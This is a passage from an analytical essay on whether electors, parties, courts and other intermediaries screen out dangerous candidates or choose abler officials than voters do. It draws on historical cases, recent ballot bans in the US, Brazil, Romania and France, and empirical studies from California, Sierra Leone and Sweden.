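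If electors are easy to fool, the last row is the most worrying. Independent votes make a group more accurate than a single elector only when each elector is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, 11 electors would choose correctly about 25% of the time, and 101 would almost always choose the worse candidate.

Pledged electors report the results of their own states' elections rather than all copying one source. The voters therefore make the judgment, and the theorem applies to them instead of to the electors, whose own knowledge adds nothing.

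The theorem also assumes there is a right answer. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that philosophers dispute it, especially for political and moral choices. The assumption is easier to defend when the question is whether a candidate would take bribes or ignore the law than when it is whose policies are best.

Strnad also shows why keeping electors apart had mixed effects. When people deliberate, a single piece of information can spread to everyone and outweigh the rest, leading them to make similar errors. But if deliberation spreads all the information, everyone can make the best possible choice. The framers had the electors meet in separate states, which reduced the risk of shared errors but gave up most of the benefit of pooling information.

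Recent research on delegated voting has found the same trade-off. In liquid democracy, people can vote for themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Some political parties use it, as do online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. Votes should flow to better-informed people, but they can also concentrate in too few hands. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and 51 of them end up with the same delegate, that delegate decides alone, and the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 60%. Strnad finds that transferring votes has inherent weaknesses of this kind, and that letting people hold back part of their voting power is a strong alternative.

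In their review of earlier work, Li and Pournaras likewise conclude that delegation improves accuracy only under certain conditions. It does at least as well as direct voting when people choose their delegates independently, with a mild preference for the more competent. But on most platforms everyone can see who is popular, so votes concentrate on a few delegates. Their own system keeps each person's choice of delegate secret until the count and lets people name backups. When popular delegates failed in experiments based on real voting data, the system cut the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%. This made delegation more reliable, but does not by itself show that the delegates judged any better.

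The system publishes every delegation only after the count, so that anyone can check the result. A similar delay could have protected the electors of 2016 from some of the threats they received before they voted. It would not have protected them from their parties afterward, and it would have made it harder for voters to know what they were choosing, which the man who complained about Samuel Miles would not have accepted.

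## Do gatekeepers keep dangerous candidates out?

When electors stopped weighing candidates, American parties took over the job. The Constitution does not mention nominations, but a party that unites behind one name before an election largely decides whom voters can seriously consider. *The Best Candidate* (2020), edited by Eugene Mazo and Michael Dimino, traces how the group that picks presidential nominees grew from a party's members of Congress to nearly the whole electorate. Each change altered what a candidate had to do to please the people choosing the nominee.

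### From the caucus to the primary

From 1800, members of Congress from the same party met in a caucus to agree on a presidential candidate. The Republican caucus backed the winner in every election through 1816. Its members knew the candidates personally, so they had the information Hamilton had wanted electors to have, but they also belonged to the sort of standing body he distrusted. *Political Parties and Presidential Ambition* (Ceaser, 1978) cites research by James Sterling Young showing that cabinet members who hoped to become president courted congressmen, which undermined the unity and independence of the executive. The caucus lost its authority in 1824, when only about a quarter of members of Congress attended and their nominee, William Crawford, finished third in the electoral vote.

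Andrew Jackson's followers, who formed the Democratic Party, moved presidential nominations to a national convention. State and local party leaders hand-picked most of the delegates until well into the twentieth century. Progressive reformers thought these leaders served party machines and rich corporations, so they campaigned for primaries, in which ordinary voters choose the nominee. By 1916 more than half the states held primaries of some kind, but the results often did not bind the convention's delegates. A candidate could use a primary to prove he could win votes, but he still had to persuade the party's leaders in private.

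This mixed system ended after the Democratic convention of 1968. The delegates nominated Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who had not entered any primaries, over Senator Eugene McCarthy, a popular opponent of the Vietnam War. After Humphrey lost the election, a party commission recommended that leaders choose fewer delegates and that conventions include more women, minorities and young people. The commission did not require primaries, but many state parties complied by holding them, which nobody had foreseen. In 1968 primaries bound 36% of each party's delegates. By 1976 they bound two-thirds of the Democratic delegates and more than half of the Republican ones.

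George Wallace, a segregationist from Alabama, ran for president under both the old and new nomination rules. In 1968 he had no hope of winning over Democratic leaders, but he still got on the general election ballot by running outside the party, and he carried five southern states. In 1972 the new rules let him compete seriously for the Democratic nomination. He won several primaries, including Florida and Michigan, but a gunman wounded him in May and ended his campaign.

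The Democrats later gave party leaders some power back by making them "superdelegates," who could vote for any candidate and made up about 15% of the convention in 2016. In 2018 the party stopped them from voting on the first ballot of a contested convention. The Republicans nominated Donald Trump in 2016 although many of their leaders opposed him. He won about 45% of the primary vote while his rivals divided the rest. A convention of party leaders might have united behind one of those rivals, which is hard for scattered primary voters to do.

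### Whether parties restrain ambition

Ceaser thinks parties can discourage demagogues as he believes the framers intended, by making popular appeals a poor route to the presidency. He counts flattery and impossible promises among those appeals, and no law can forbid either. He credits Martin Van Buren, who helped organize Jackson's party in the 1820s, with turning to parties for this purpose. Van Buren believed that the 1824 election, which had no real contest between parties, encouraged candidates to build personal followings. He thought competition between two moderate parties would tie each candidate to principles and colleagues he had not chosen.

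Woodrow Wilson, by contrast, proposed national primaries in which each contender would take a program directly to the people, and the winner would then make the party serve him. Wilson relied on the people's wisdom and the leader's self-restraint to keep this safe. According to Ceaser, the post-1968 reformers accepted the same assumption.

The political theorist Andrew Sabl agrees that the framers meant to weed out demagogues, but he dates the failure of their plan much earlier. In Good Authority's *The Constitution was designed to weed out demagogues. Now it encourages them* (2016), he points out that by the 1820s and 1830s subsidized mail was carrying partisan newspapers across the country. Millions of people who had never seen Jackson loved him, and a national party could unite them behind him. Sabl concludes that candidates now need the "arts of popularity" to win, so any competent party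 will nominate someone good at them. Modern parties offer a different protection, an opposition with every reason to expose the government's abuses.

Giving nominations back to party leaders should help keep dangerous candidates out if Ceaser is right, but if Sabl is right, leaders who want to win will choose much the same people as primary voters do. Jackson is a difficult case for Ceaser, because he was the first major beneficiary of Van Buren's party and his enemies called him a demagogue. A speech could also sway a convention. In 1896 William Jennings Bryan, aged 36, attacked the gold standard before more than 900 Democratic delegates, who nominated him the next day. His opponents called him a demagogue too, and he lost the election.

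Ceaser's view has better support in *How Democracies Die* (2018), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt. They write that the carmaker Henry Ford, who published antisemitic propaganda, did well in presidential polls in 1923, but that party leaders never seriously considered him. Closed parties were probably better at stopping outsiders like Ford than their own most popular members.

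### Outsiders in Europe, 1848 to 2016

Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that would-be autocrats often come to power with help from established politicians who expect to use and control them. They give gatekeepers four warning signs: rejecting democratic rules, denying that opponents are legitimate, tolerating violence, and being willing to restrict opponents' civil liberties. This test depends on what a candidate has said and done, so gatekeepers don't have to guess whether he is able or sincere. The table lists four of their European cases and adds France in 1848.

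| Case | What voters did | What established politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1848 | Elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte president with about 74% of the vote | The Assembly declined to choose the president itself |
| Italy, 1922 | Gave the Fascists about 35 of 535 seats in 1921 | The king refused to declare martial law and asked Mussolini to form a government |
| Germany, 1933 | Rejected Hitler for president in 1932, but made his party the largest in parliament | President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor |
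| Belgium, 1937 | Rejected Léon Degrelle in a Brussels by-election by 76% to 19% | The main parties all backed the prime minister against him |
| Austria, 2016 | Rejected Norbert Hofer for president by 54% to 46% | Leading conservatives supported his opponent, a former Green leader |

Germany is the strongest evidence against trusting a small body of gatekeepers. In April 1932 voters chose Hindenburg over Hitler for president by 53% to 37%, but nine months later Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, had arranged the appointment, expecting a cabinet with only three Nazis to control Hitler. In Italy, the liberal prime minister Giovanni Giolitti had made a similar mistake in 1921 by including Fascists in his electoral alliance, which gave them seats and respectability.

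In Belgium and Austria the voters made the final decision. Politicians helped by keeping their own supporters from dividing the vote, so these cases show the value of good advice from party leaders more than that of letting them decide. Austria is also a doubtful example of a danger averted. Hofer's Freedom Party rejects the charge that it threatens democracy. A year after Hofer lost, the conservatives formed a coalition with his party, he became a minister, and Austria remained a democracy. He may have been harmless as president too, or he may have had fewer opportunities to do harm as a minister.

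France in 1848 is the best case for screening candidates. A revolution had replaced the monarchy with a republic, and the new Assembly debated how to choose a president. Jules Grévy, who feared that a popular president could make himself a monarch, wanted the Assembly to appoint the head of government and be able to dismiss him. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine persuaded the deputies to leave the choice to the people, even if they chose badly. Another deputy proposed excluding members of former ruling families. Louis-Napoleon, Napoleon's nephew, objected and spoke so poorly that the proposal's sponsor withdrew it as unnecessary.

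The deputy had assumed that Louis-Napoleon was harmless because he spoke badly, but his famous name attracted voters without oratory, and he won in December with about 5.4 million votes. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and in 1851 the Assembly fell short of the three-quarters majority needed to change that rule. He overthrew the republic that December. If the Assembly had chosen the president, it would probably have picked General Cavaignac, who already headed the government and had the confidence of most deputies. But several leading conservatives had supported Louis-Napoleon because they thought they could manage him, so elites helped this outsider into office as well.

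Louis-Napoleon had tried to seize power in 1836 and 1840, and Hitler had attempted a coup in 1923. Levitsky and Ziblatt's test would have identified both men as dangerous. The politicians who admitted them knew about these attempts and either discounted them or thought the risk worth taking, so better information would not have been enough to keep them out.

A handful of chosen cases cannot show how often gatekeepers succeed. Scholars remember Hitler because of what he did in power, while few people study outsiders who governed normally after elites admitted them. No one knows how many of the people elites kept out would have been harmless, either. Federalists warned in 1800 that Thomas Jefferson was a dangerous demagogue, but he left office peacefully after two terms. The cases also differ greatly in party size, and it is much easier for elites to unite against a small party. Degrelle's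 party had won about 11% of the Belgian vote in 1936, while Hitler's won 33% of the German vote in November 1932.

Larger comparisons avoid some of these problems. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), study the parties of democratically elected leaders around the world from 1991 to 2020. They find that democracy is more likely to decline under a leader whose party exists mainly to promote that leader's career. Their explanation, which resembles Ceaser's, is that politicians who owe their careers to one leader have little reason or power to resist. Miguel Carreras (2014) found that Latin American presidents from outside the established parties were more likely to come into serious conflict with their legislatures.

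These results support Van Buren's hope that an established party would restrain its leader, but they do not show that changing the nomination rules would make a country safer. A leader who already intends to take power may build a personal party for that purpose, and outsiders tend to win when voters have lost faith in the existing parties.

Andrew Hall (2015) made a cleaner comparison using close primaries for the U.S. House. When an extremist narrowly beat a more moderate candidate for the nomination, the party's chance of winning the seat fell by at least 35 percentage points. General-election voters therefore did some screening themselves. But Hall measured extremism by who gave a candidate money, which doesn't separate extremists who respect the constitution from demagogues, who may hold ordinary views.

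### How many sound candidates a filter rejects

A simple example shows why even a fairly accurate gatekeeper provokes anger. Suppose 1,000 people seek office and 50 of them are dangerous, meaning they would try to overthrow the constitution. The gatekeeper rejects 80% of the dangerous candidates and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 |

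Only 10 of the 770 admitted candidates are dangerous, or about 1.3%, compared with 5% before the screening. But 190 of the 230 rejected candidates, about 83%, are sound. The gatekeeper's defenders can correctly say that it has removed most of the danger, and a rejected candidate's followers can correctly say that it is usually wrong about the people it rejects. Agreeing on the gatekeeper's accuracy would therefore not end their quarrel.

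If one of the 10 dangerous candidates wins, everyone finds out, but nobody can identify the 190 sound ones who were kept out, because they never govern. Every excluded candidate's followers will believe that theirs was one of the 190. If the gatekeepers are mostly rich, as Melancton Smith expected, many of the 190 may also be people who would have spoken for the poor.

For even half of its rejections to be correct, this gatekeeper would have to reject no more than about 4% of sound candidates. One way to reach that rate is to require two gatekeepers to agree on each rejection. If both have the original error rates and judge independently, they will reject 32 dangerous candidates and 38 sound ones. The number of sound candidates excluded falls by four-fifths, while the dangerous share of those admitted rises only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Adding a second gatekeeper brings no improvement if that gatekeeper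 copies the first.

A gatekeeper can also wait for strong evidence before considering anyone for exclusion. If half of the people it considers are dangerous, only 20% of its rejections are mistakes at the same error rates. Courts generally work this way, since they need a charge and proof to bar a candidate. But they won't stop a dangerous person who has not yet broken any law.

### Candidates barred by law

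Section 3 of the U.S. Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, bars from office anyone who took an oath as an official to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In December 2023 Colorado's supreme court ruled four to three that this applied to Trump because of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and ordered him off the state's primary ballot. Trump denied having engaged in insurrection, and his lawyers argued that the voters should decide. The voters who had brought the case replied that the ban, like the minimum age, was a qualification for office that an election cannot waive.

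In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that states cannot enforce Section 3 against candidates for federal office, partly because one state might exclude a presidential candidate whom another allowed. Five justices also said enforcement required legislation from Congress. The Court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection. He won the presidency that November. The ruling leaves any future ban to Congress, where members of his party would have to vote on it.

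Brazil has a national election court, so it avoids conflicting state decisions. In June 2023 that court voted five to two to bar former president Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030. He had summoned foreign ambassadors before the 2022 election and attacked the country's voting machines without evidence. His lawyers said he had only expressed doubts about the system, but the majority held that he had abused his office to help his campaign. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court also convicted him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Bolsonaro denies the plot, and his supporters accuse the judges of persecution. The 2023 ban covered the October 2026 election, and in December 2025 his son Flávio announced that Bolsonaro had chosen him to run instead.

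Brazil's earlier experience shows the harm a mistaken exclusion can do. In 2018 the same electoral court barred Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading the polls, because of a corruption conviction, and Bolsonaro won the election. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions because the wrong court had tried him, and in 2022 he beat Bolsonaro. The annulment did not establish that Lula was innocent, but an invalid conviction had kept the leading candidate off the ballot, and the 2018 election could not be rerun.

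Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the country's entire presidential election on December 6, 2024, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, had won the first round in November with nearly 23% of the vote. In Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, cites violations of voters' and candidates' rights and of campaign finance rules. She says declassified files had shown a spectacular rise in Georgescu's popularity, while he declared no spending.

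In March 2025 the court also upheld a decision to bar Georgescu from the new election. According to JURIST's *Romania court upholds decision barring presidential candidate Georgescu from upcoming election* (2025), he was leading the polls with 40%, and the stated reason for barring him was that he had failed in his constitutional duty to uphold democracy. Barring a candidate for that reason is much closer to judging him dangerous than enforcing a campaign finance rule is. Verfassungsblog's *Romanian Militant Democracy in Action* (2025) defends the rulings under the doctrine of militant democracy, which holds that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to destroy it.

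Critics of the annulment attacked both the evidence and the procedure. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy told Brussels Signal (2025) that the declassified files offered no concrete evidence of Russian interference. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, said that courts should cancel elections only in very exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified information (Radio Romania International, *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections*, 2025). In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH took this to mean that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. That goes further than the Commission, whose *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) explains that it was answering a general question and did not examine the Romanian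 ruling.

The argument was still going on in late 2026. After the opposition party AUR published a 432-page report on the annulment, President Nicușor Dan, who had won the new election, said the court had acted because of opaque campaign funding and promotion and the abuse of social media, not because of Russian influence (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). If he is right, the ruling depends less on intelligence files than its critics think, but it is also harder to explain why one candidate's violations justified canceling the votes for all the others.

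Georgescu is on trial for complicity in an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, and he appeared in court on December 2, according to Buciu (2026), in *Călin Georgescu a ajuns la Curtea de Apel București*. Prosecutors have also charged him with fraud in a separate case, for which he has been in custody since September 29, according to Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*. Neither case has produced a verdict. Excluding him did not remove his following. AUR's leader, George Simion, won about 41% in the first round of the new election, close to Georgescu's share in the polls, before losing to Dan in the second.

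In France the ban is a penalty for a crime. In March 2025 a Paris court convicted Marine Le Pen, the longtime leader of the National Rally, of misusing European Union funds and barred her from running for office for five years, starting immediately. Reuters' *French Court set to rule on Le Pen's embezzlement appeal* (2026) puts the sum that she and others misappropriated at more than 4 million euros. Le Pen says her party acted in good faith and that she did not enrich herself. Misusing funds is weak evidence of whether she would threaten the constitution, so the ban is a poor filter for dangerous candidates. But the ban is easier to defend as impartial, because the judges did not have to predict what she would do as president.

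On July 7, 2026, an appeals court upheld Le Pen's conviction but cut the ban to 45 months and suspended 30 of them. The remaining 15 months had run out about a week earlier. Charlotte Schmitt-Leonardy thinks the judges considered the political effect of the sentence as well as Le Pen's guilt (*When Lady Justice Lifts Her Blindfold, Briefly*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Greens' leader, Marine Tondelier, called the result favorable treatment for a leading politician. Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left and Laurent Wauquiez on the right, both opponents of Le Pen, warned against using courts to eliminate political rivals. Courts that consider a sentence's effect on an election may give popular defendants lighter sentences, though they may remove the voters' favorite if they ignore it.

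Le Pen has appealed again, this time to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. The appeal suspends her sentence, including a year under electronic monitoring, and she is campaigning and leads the polls, according to 24matins' *Le Pen face à une échéance judiciaire clé avant la présidentielle* (2026). The court will hear constitutional objections on December 16 and could give its final ruling in late March or early April, weeks before the first round on April 18, 2027.

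Even her right to run is in dispute. RTL's *Marine Le Pen est toujours inéligible* (2026) reports that a former senior judge believes she remains ineligible until the Court of Cassation rules, and that she has complained about him to the body that oversees judges. Schmitt-Leonardy finds the argument that the appeals court's shorter ban applies more persuasive. Candidates must register by mid-March, so the Constitutional Council, which draws up the official list, may have to decide before the Court of Cassation rules.

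## Do intermediaries choose abler people than voters do?

To test John Jay's confidence in select assemblies, researchers need a measure of ability, and the evidence is weakest on this point. They can count years of schooling, score intelligence tests or calculate the interest a city pays on its debt, but none of these measures political judgment, such as knowing when to compromise or whether to believe a general who promises a short war.

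Changing who chooses an official usually also changes who can dismiss them. If appointed officials do better, they may be more capable, or they may work harder because their employer is watching. Most of the studies cannot fully separate these explanations.

### Treasurers, regulators and judges

The best evidence for intermediaries comes from city treasurers in California, whose job is narrow and technical. They manage their city's debt but do not decide how much to borrow. Most cities there began with an elected treasurer, but voters can pass a referendum to let the city council appoint one instead. *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (Whalley, 2010) compares cities where such a referendum narrowly passed with cities where it narrowly failed. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

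Cities with elected treasurers paid over 15% more to borrow than those with appointed ones, but they were also poorer and deeper in debt, so lenders might have charged them more anyway. The referendum comparison still favors appointment. An early version of the study estimated that appointment saved 13% to 23% of borrowing costs, and *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (Whalley 2013), the published version, estimated 19% to 31%.

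Appointed treasurers saved money mainly by replacing expensive old debt with cheaper new debt, which takes attention and skill. An elected treasurer only has to live in the city and, usually, have no criminal conviction, while a council can look for someone with a degree in finance. Whalley tried to find out whether the appointed treasurers were better educated, but many cities had kept poor records. His results do not show whether councils found abler people or just supervised them better.

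The estimate is also imprecise. The published study covers 352 cities, according to Chicago Policy Review's *IOU*, but far fewer of them held a referendum. The 2010 version had 36 referendums, ten of which passed. One of its estimates is that the interest rate fell by 0.89 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.34, so the true effect could easily be as small as 0.2 points or as large as 1.6. The saving may shrink with time, because a new treasurer can refinance a predecessor's neglected debt only once.

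Utility regulators do technical work too, but here election seems to help the public more. Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that when a politician appoints the regulator, voters judge that politician on many other issues, and few of them vote on electricity prices. Utilities care a great deal about prices, so the politician has a reason to please them. When voters elect the regulator, regulation is the only issue, and a party does best by running a candidate who favors consumers. Evidence from U.S. states supports this argument, as elected regulators set lower electricity prices.

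But low prices are a doubtful measure of ability. A regulator who wants to be popular could hold prices so low that the utility neglects its power lines, and customers might not notice until after the next election. Whalley similarly cautions that officials in studies of regulators and judges may be following public opinion instead of doing the job well. He cites a 2006 study by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that workers file more employment discrimination suits where judges face election. This suggests that workers expect elected judges to be more sympathetic, but it doesn't show which judges decide cases better.

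Two studies of state supreme courts come closer to measuring the quality of judges' work. Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner (2010) found that appointed judges wrote somewhat better opinions, while elected judges wrote many more. They concluded that the extra output made up for the difference in quality, and that elected judges did not appear less independent. Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod (2021) used reforms between 1947 and 1994 to compare judges who reached the same court in different ways. Later courts cited opinions by judges chosen in partisan elections less often than opinions by judges chosen in nonpartisan elections or by expert commissions.

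Ash and MacLeod's result doesn't fully support either side. Judges chosen by expert commissions did better than those chosen in partisan elections, as Jay would have expected, but so did judges elected without party labels on the ballot. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a bad opinion on an important question may attract many of them. Still, the study holds the job and the judges' current incentives fixed better than most, so it provides stronger evidence about selection itself.

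Researchers also disagree about whether cities are run more efficiently by an elected mayor or by a professional manager whom the council appoints, as many American councils do.

### The Senate before and after 1913

Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins (2009) used the Seventeenth Amendment to test a theory that state legislators, who followed politics closely, could tell what a senator was doing, while ordinary voters mostly could not. If so, direct election should have made senators more responsive to public opinion but also freer to pursue their own aims. Senators' voting records supported both predictions, and the House showed no similar changes.

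The comparison with the House helps to rule out general shifts in national politics. But many states had already given voters a say in choosing senators before 1913, which would tend to hide part of the amendment's effect. Gailmard and Jenkins also measured how senators voted, which is not direct evidence of whether the legislatures had chosen abler men. Their results give some support to a more modest claim, that intermediaries keep better watch on an official than voters do.

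For *Electing the Senate* (2015), Wendy Schiller and Charles Stewart collected the votes that state legislators cast for senators from 1871 to 1913. The majority party could usually win the seat, but it had much less control over who competed for it, and its members often fought among themselves. Money and personal ambition dominated many contests. The process was far from the careful comparison of merit that Jay had predicted, although a corrupt or quarrelsome process can still produce an able senator.

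### Advice from voters in Sierra Leone

A randomized experiment can avoid many of these problems, but political parties rarely let outsiders experiment with their nominations. For *An Experiment in Candidate Selection* (2021), Casey, Kamara and Meriggi persuaded both major parties in Sierra Leone to do so before the 2018 parliamentary elections. Each party offered its nominations in 46 of the country's 132 constituencies, making 92 in total, and the researchers randomly picked 23 of each party's 46 for a new procedure.

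Under the usual procedure, party officials recommended candidates and voters had no direct say. Under the new one, would-be candidates presented their qualifications and debated policy at a party convention broadcast on local radio. Pollsters then asked a representative sample of registered voters whom they preferred, and party officials received the results in a one-page report, which they could ignore.

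The voters' favorite won 61% of the nominations under the new procedure and 38% under the old one. The new nominees also had better records of providing roads, classrooms and similar projects in their constituencies. Over three years, they had worked on an average of about half a project more than nominees under the old procedure, who averaged roughly two. They also scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a broader index of such work.

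That improvement is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for having tested nine groups of traits. Professional qualifications hardly changed. Scores for cognitive ability were slightly lower under the new procedure, though this could be chance, and the would-be candidates in those constituencies had scored lower to begin with. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that voters' advice led parties to choose people with better local records, but none that it led them to choose cleverer people.

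Voters and officials both preferred people who had done more for the constituency, though the researchers had expected the two groups to want different things. Both also preferred people who returned an excess payment for travel, which the researchers used as a test of conscientiousness. The officials gave about twice as much weight to professional qualifications as voters did. The officials' main weakness was not knowing what voters thought. About 90% of officials believed that local voters shared their first choice, but only about half of those were right. In a third of the contests, none of the officials surveyed could name the voters' favorite.

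Payments may have helped people win nominations, but the parties were not simply selling nominations to the highest bidder. Would-be candidates gave their parties an average of $2,477, or 34 times the monthly minimum wage, which must have kept many poor people out. Under the usual procedure, the nominee reported having paid the most in 36% of contests. Chance would produce a figure of around 25%, since about four people competed for each nomination. Replacing low reports with rivals' estimates raises the 36% to 51%.

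To see whether the new procedure led to better government, the researchers followed the 48 winners in constituencies that their parties were almost sure to win. Eighteen months after the election, those nominated under the new procedure had spent about 23% more on verified development projects. The sample was too small to rule out chance, especially after the pandemic interrupted data collection. Because party officials kept the final decision, the experiment compared intermediaries well informed by voters with poorly informed ones, rather than testing binding primaries. On binding primaries, Casey and colleagues cite Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder, who found that American primaries help select competent candidates for safe seats without an incumbent. The general election does little to screen candidates for such seats.

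*Candidate Entry into Local Government* (Casey 2025) describes an attempt in Sierra Leone to use the kind of local knowledge that Hume valued. Casey's team first held open meetings to nominate people for local councils, but local elites took over and many others, including women, would not speak. The team then visited 15,803 households in 190 rural wards and asked people in private whom they would nominate. The ten people named most often in each ward went on to a detailed assessment.

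The top nominees did slightly better than sitting councillors at planning projects (3.95 against 3.77) and slightly worse on a test of abstract reasoning (3.66 against 3.88 out of 8), so the report's conclusion that they had better cognitive abilities seems mistaken. More strikingly, 63% of the top nominees came from chiefdom ruling families, compared with 16% of councillors. The nominees all came from rural wards, which may explain part of this gap, but the gap is very large. It suggests that privacy reduced the elite's control over the discussion but not its prestige. Melancton Smith's "natural aristocracy" may therefore do well in small districts as well as large ones. A randomized trial will show how parties respond when they receive such names, but the analysis was still under way in March 2025.

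### Able politicians and mediocre leaders in Sweden

Swedish voters choose mainly among party lists, on which local parties have already ranked the candidates. The largest party in a town's governing coalition then picks the mayor. Since 1998 voters have been able to mark a favorite candidate on the list, but this has changed few results.

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the people on these lists to their tax records and, for men born from 1951 to 1980, to the tests they took at about 18 for military service. The army scored recruits from 1 to 9 on cognitive ability and on leadership, which a psychologist assessed in an interview. Average scores on both rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both, the same as chief executives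 of firms with 25 to 250 employees, though the mayors earned much less.

Privilege does not explain much of this. Councillors also scored well above their own brothers. That gap was 70% as large as their lead over the general population in cognitive ability, and 78% as large in leadership. Their fathers' incomes were close to those of the population as a whole. Parties can therefore choose able people without favoring the rich, which Smith had doubted. The study cannot show whether voters would have done worse, since it has no comparison group of directly elected Swedish mayors. Sweden is also a rich, stable country whose parties compete hard and whose voters tell pollsters that they want competent politicians.

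The Swedish data also show the risk of using education to measure ability. Years of schooling had a correlation of 0.51 with the cognitive score, 0.30 with the leadership score and only 0.08 with earnings relative to people of similar age, education and work. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) A study that relied on degrees alone could easily rank two groups of politicians in the wrong order. The military tests are better, but they measured men at 18 and were meant to pick officers.

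Party leaders may also have reasons to avoid the ablest candidates. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) models a local leader who chooses what share of the party's candidates will be competent. A larger share helps the party win votes but makes the leader more likely to be replaced. The leader survives if his or her own competence exceeds the share of competent followers plus a random shock to the leader's popularity.

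If ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, a leader with a competence of 0.8 has a 65% chance of surviving when half the followers are competent and a 40% chance when they all are. For a leader with a competence of 0.2, the chance falls from 35% to 10%. Both lose 25 percentage points, but the less competent leader loses over two-thirds of the original chance of survival, and so has more reason to keep able people off the list.

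The researchers tested this on seven parties in Sweden's 290 municipalities from 1982 to 2014, measuring competence by comparing each politician's earnings with those of similar people. More competent leaders did have more competent followers, but this could have other explanations, such as an attractive local party drawing both. A better test came in 1993, when the Social Democrats required every local party to alternate men and women on its list. This forced leaders, most of them men, to give up many of the places they had controlled.

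After the quota, the competence of elected women stayed about the same and that of elected men rose, most of all where the quota brought in the most women. Opponents of quotas had feared that quality would fall. Besley and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to mediocre male leaders leaving and their successors choosing abler candidates. Councillors take part in party life for about seven years on average before they win a seat, so the mediocre leaders could probably see who was able. They probably also had a reason not to promote those people.

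### When intermediaries choose well

The results are easier to reconcile if intermediaries choose well only when they know the candidates and have a reason to want good ones. The table applies this explanation to four of the cases.

| Who chooses | What they can judge | What may pull them away from merit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California councils choosing treasurers | The city's borrowing costs | Not much, since the job offers little power | Cheaper borrowing |
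| State politicians choosing utility regulators | Technical qualifications | Utilities care about prices more than most voters do | Higher electricity prices |
| Party officials in Sierra Leone choosing candidates | Careers and qualifications, but not local opinion | Payments and party loyalty, to some extent | Probably weaker local records than with voters' advice |
| Swedish party leaders choosing followers | Years of work in the party | Fear of being replaced | Able politicians overall, but weaker ones under weak leaders |

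Appointment is therefore not better than election simply because a job is technical. Treasurers and utility regulators both do technical work, but a council gains from cheaper borrowing, while a politician may gain more from pleasing a utility than from keeping prices low. Legal skill is hard for voters to assess, so expert commissions ought to have a large advantage in choosing judges, but nonpartisan elections also did better than partisan ones. Removing the party label may have helped by making voters look for some other reason to choose a judge.

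Swedish parties still promoted able people on average, even though such people could become rivals to their leaders, presumably because leading a party that keeps losing is worth little. Where one party is sure to win, its leaders risk much less by choosing loyal mediocrities.

This explanation came after the results, and four cases from three countries, with different measures of success, are too few to test it well. If it is right, the framers' electors seem badly placed to choose an able president. A council bears the consequences of its choice of treasurer and can replace a bad one, but presidential electors had no further authority over the person they chose and little stake in whether the president governed well.

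### How a gatekeeper changes who applies

People decide whether to run partly by guessing who will judge them. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming a fixed pool of candidates, as did the earlier toy model of competence and persuasiveness. Koren (2023) studies such decisions in *The Gatekeeper Effect*, using a mathematical model of hiring that also applies to some political nominations.

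In the model, a candidate is either suited to the job or not, and has only a rough idea which. Anyone who applies first faces a gatekeeper, who is right with probability *q*. Those who pass take a test that costs them time and money. Suited candidates always pass the test, and unsuited ones sometimes do. If *p* is a candidate's own estimate of the chance of being suited, and half of all potential candidates are suited, the candidate applies when

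*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *C* × (1 − *q*)/*q*,

where *C* depends on the cost of the test and the chance that an unsuited person passes it. Without a gatekeeper, the last fraction drops out. A more accurate gatekeeper makes that fraction smaller, so people with less confidence in themselves apply. They reason that the gatekeeper will probably stop them before they waste money on a test they would fail. Better screening therefore attracts a weaker field.

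To see how much this can matter, suppose the test costs half of what the job is worth, 20% of unsuited people pass it, and candidates' estimates of their own suitability are right on average and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. *C* is then 0.6. A decision counts as correct if a suited person gets the job or an unsuited person does not, even if the unsuited person never applied.

| Gatekeeper | Lowest self-estimate at which people apply | Correct decisions |
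|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 89% |
| Right 60% of the time | 29% | 76% |
| Right 80% of the time | 13% | 88% |
| Right 90% of the time | 6% | 94% |

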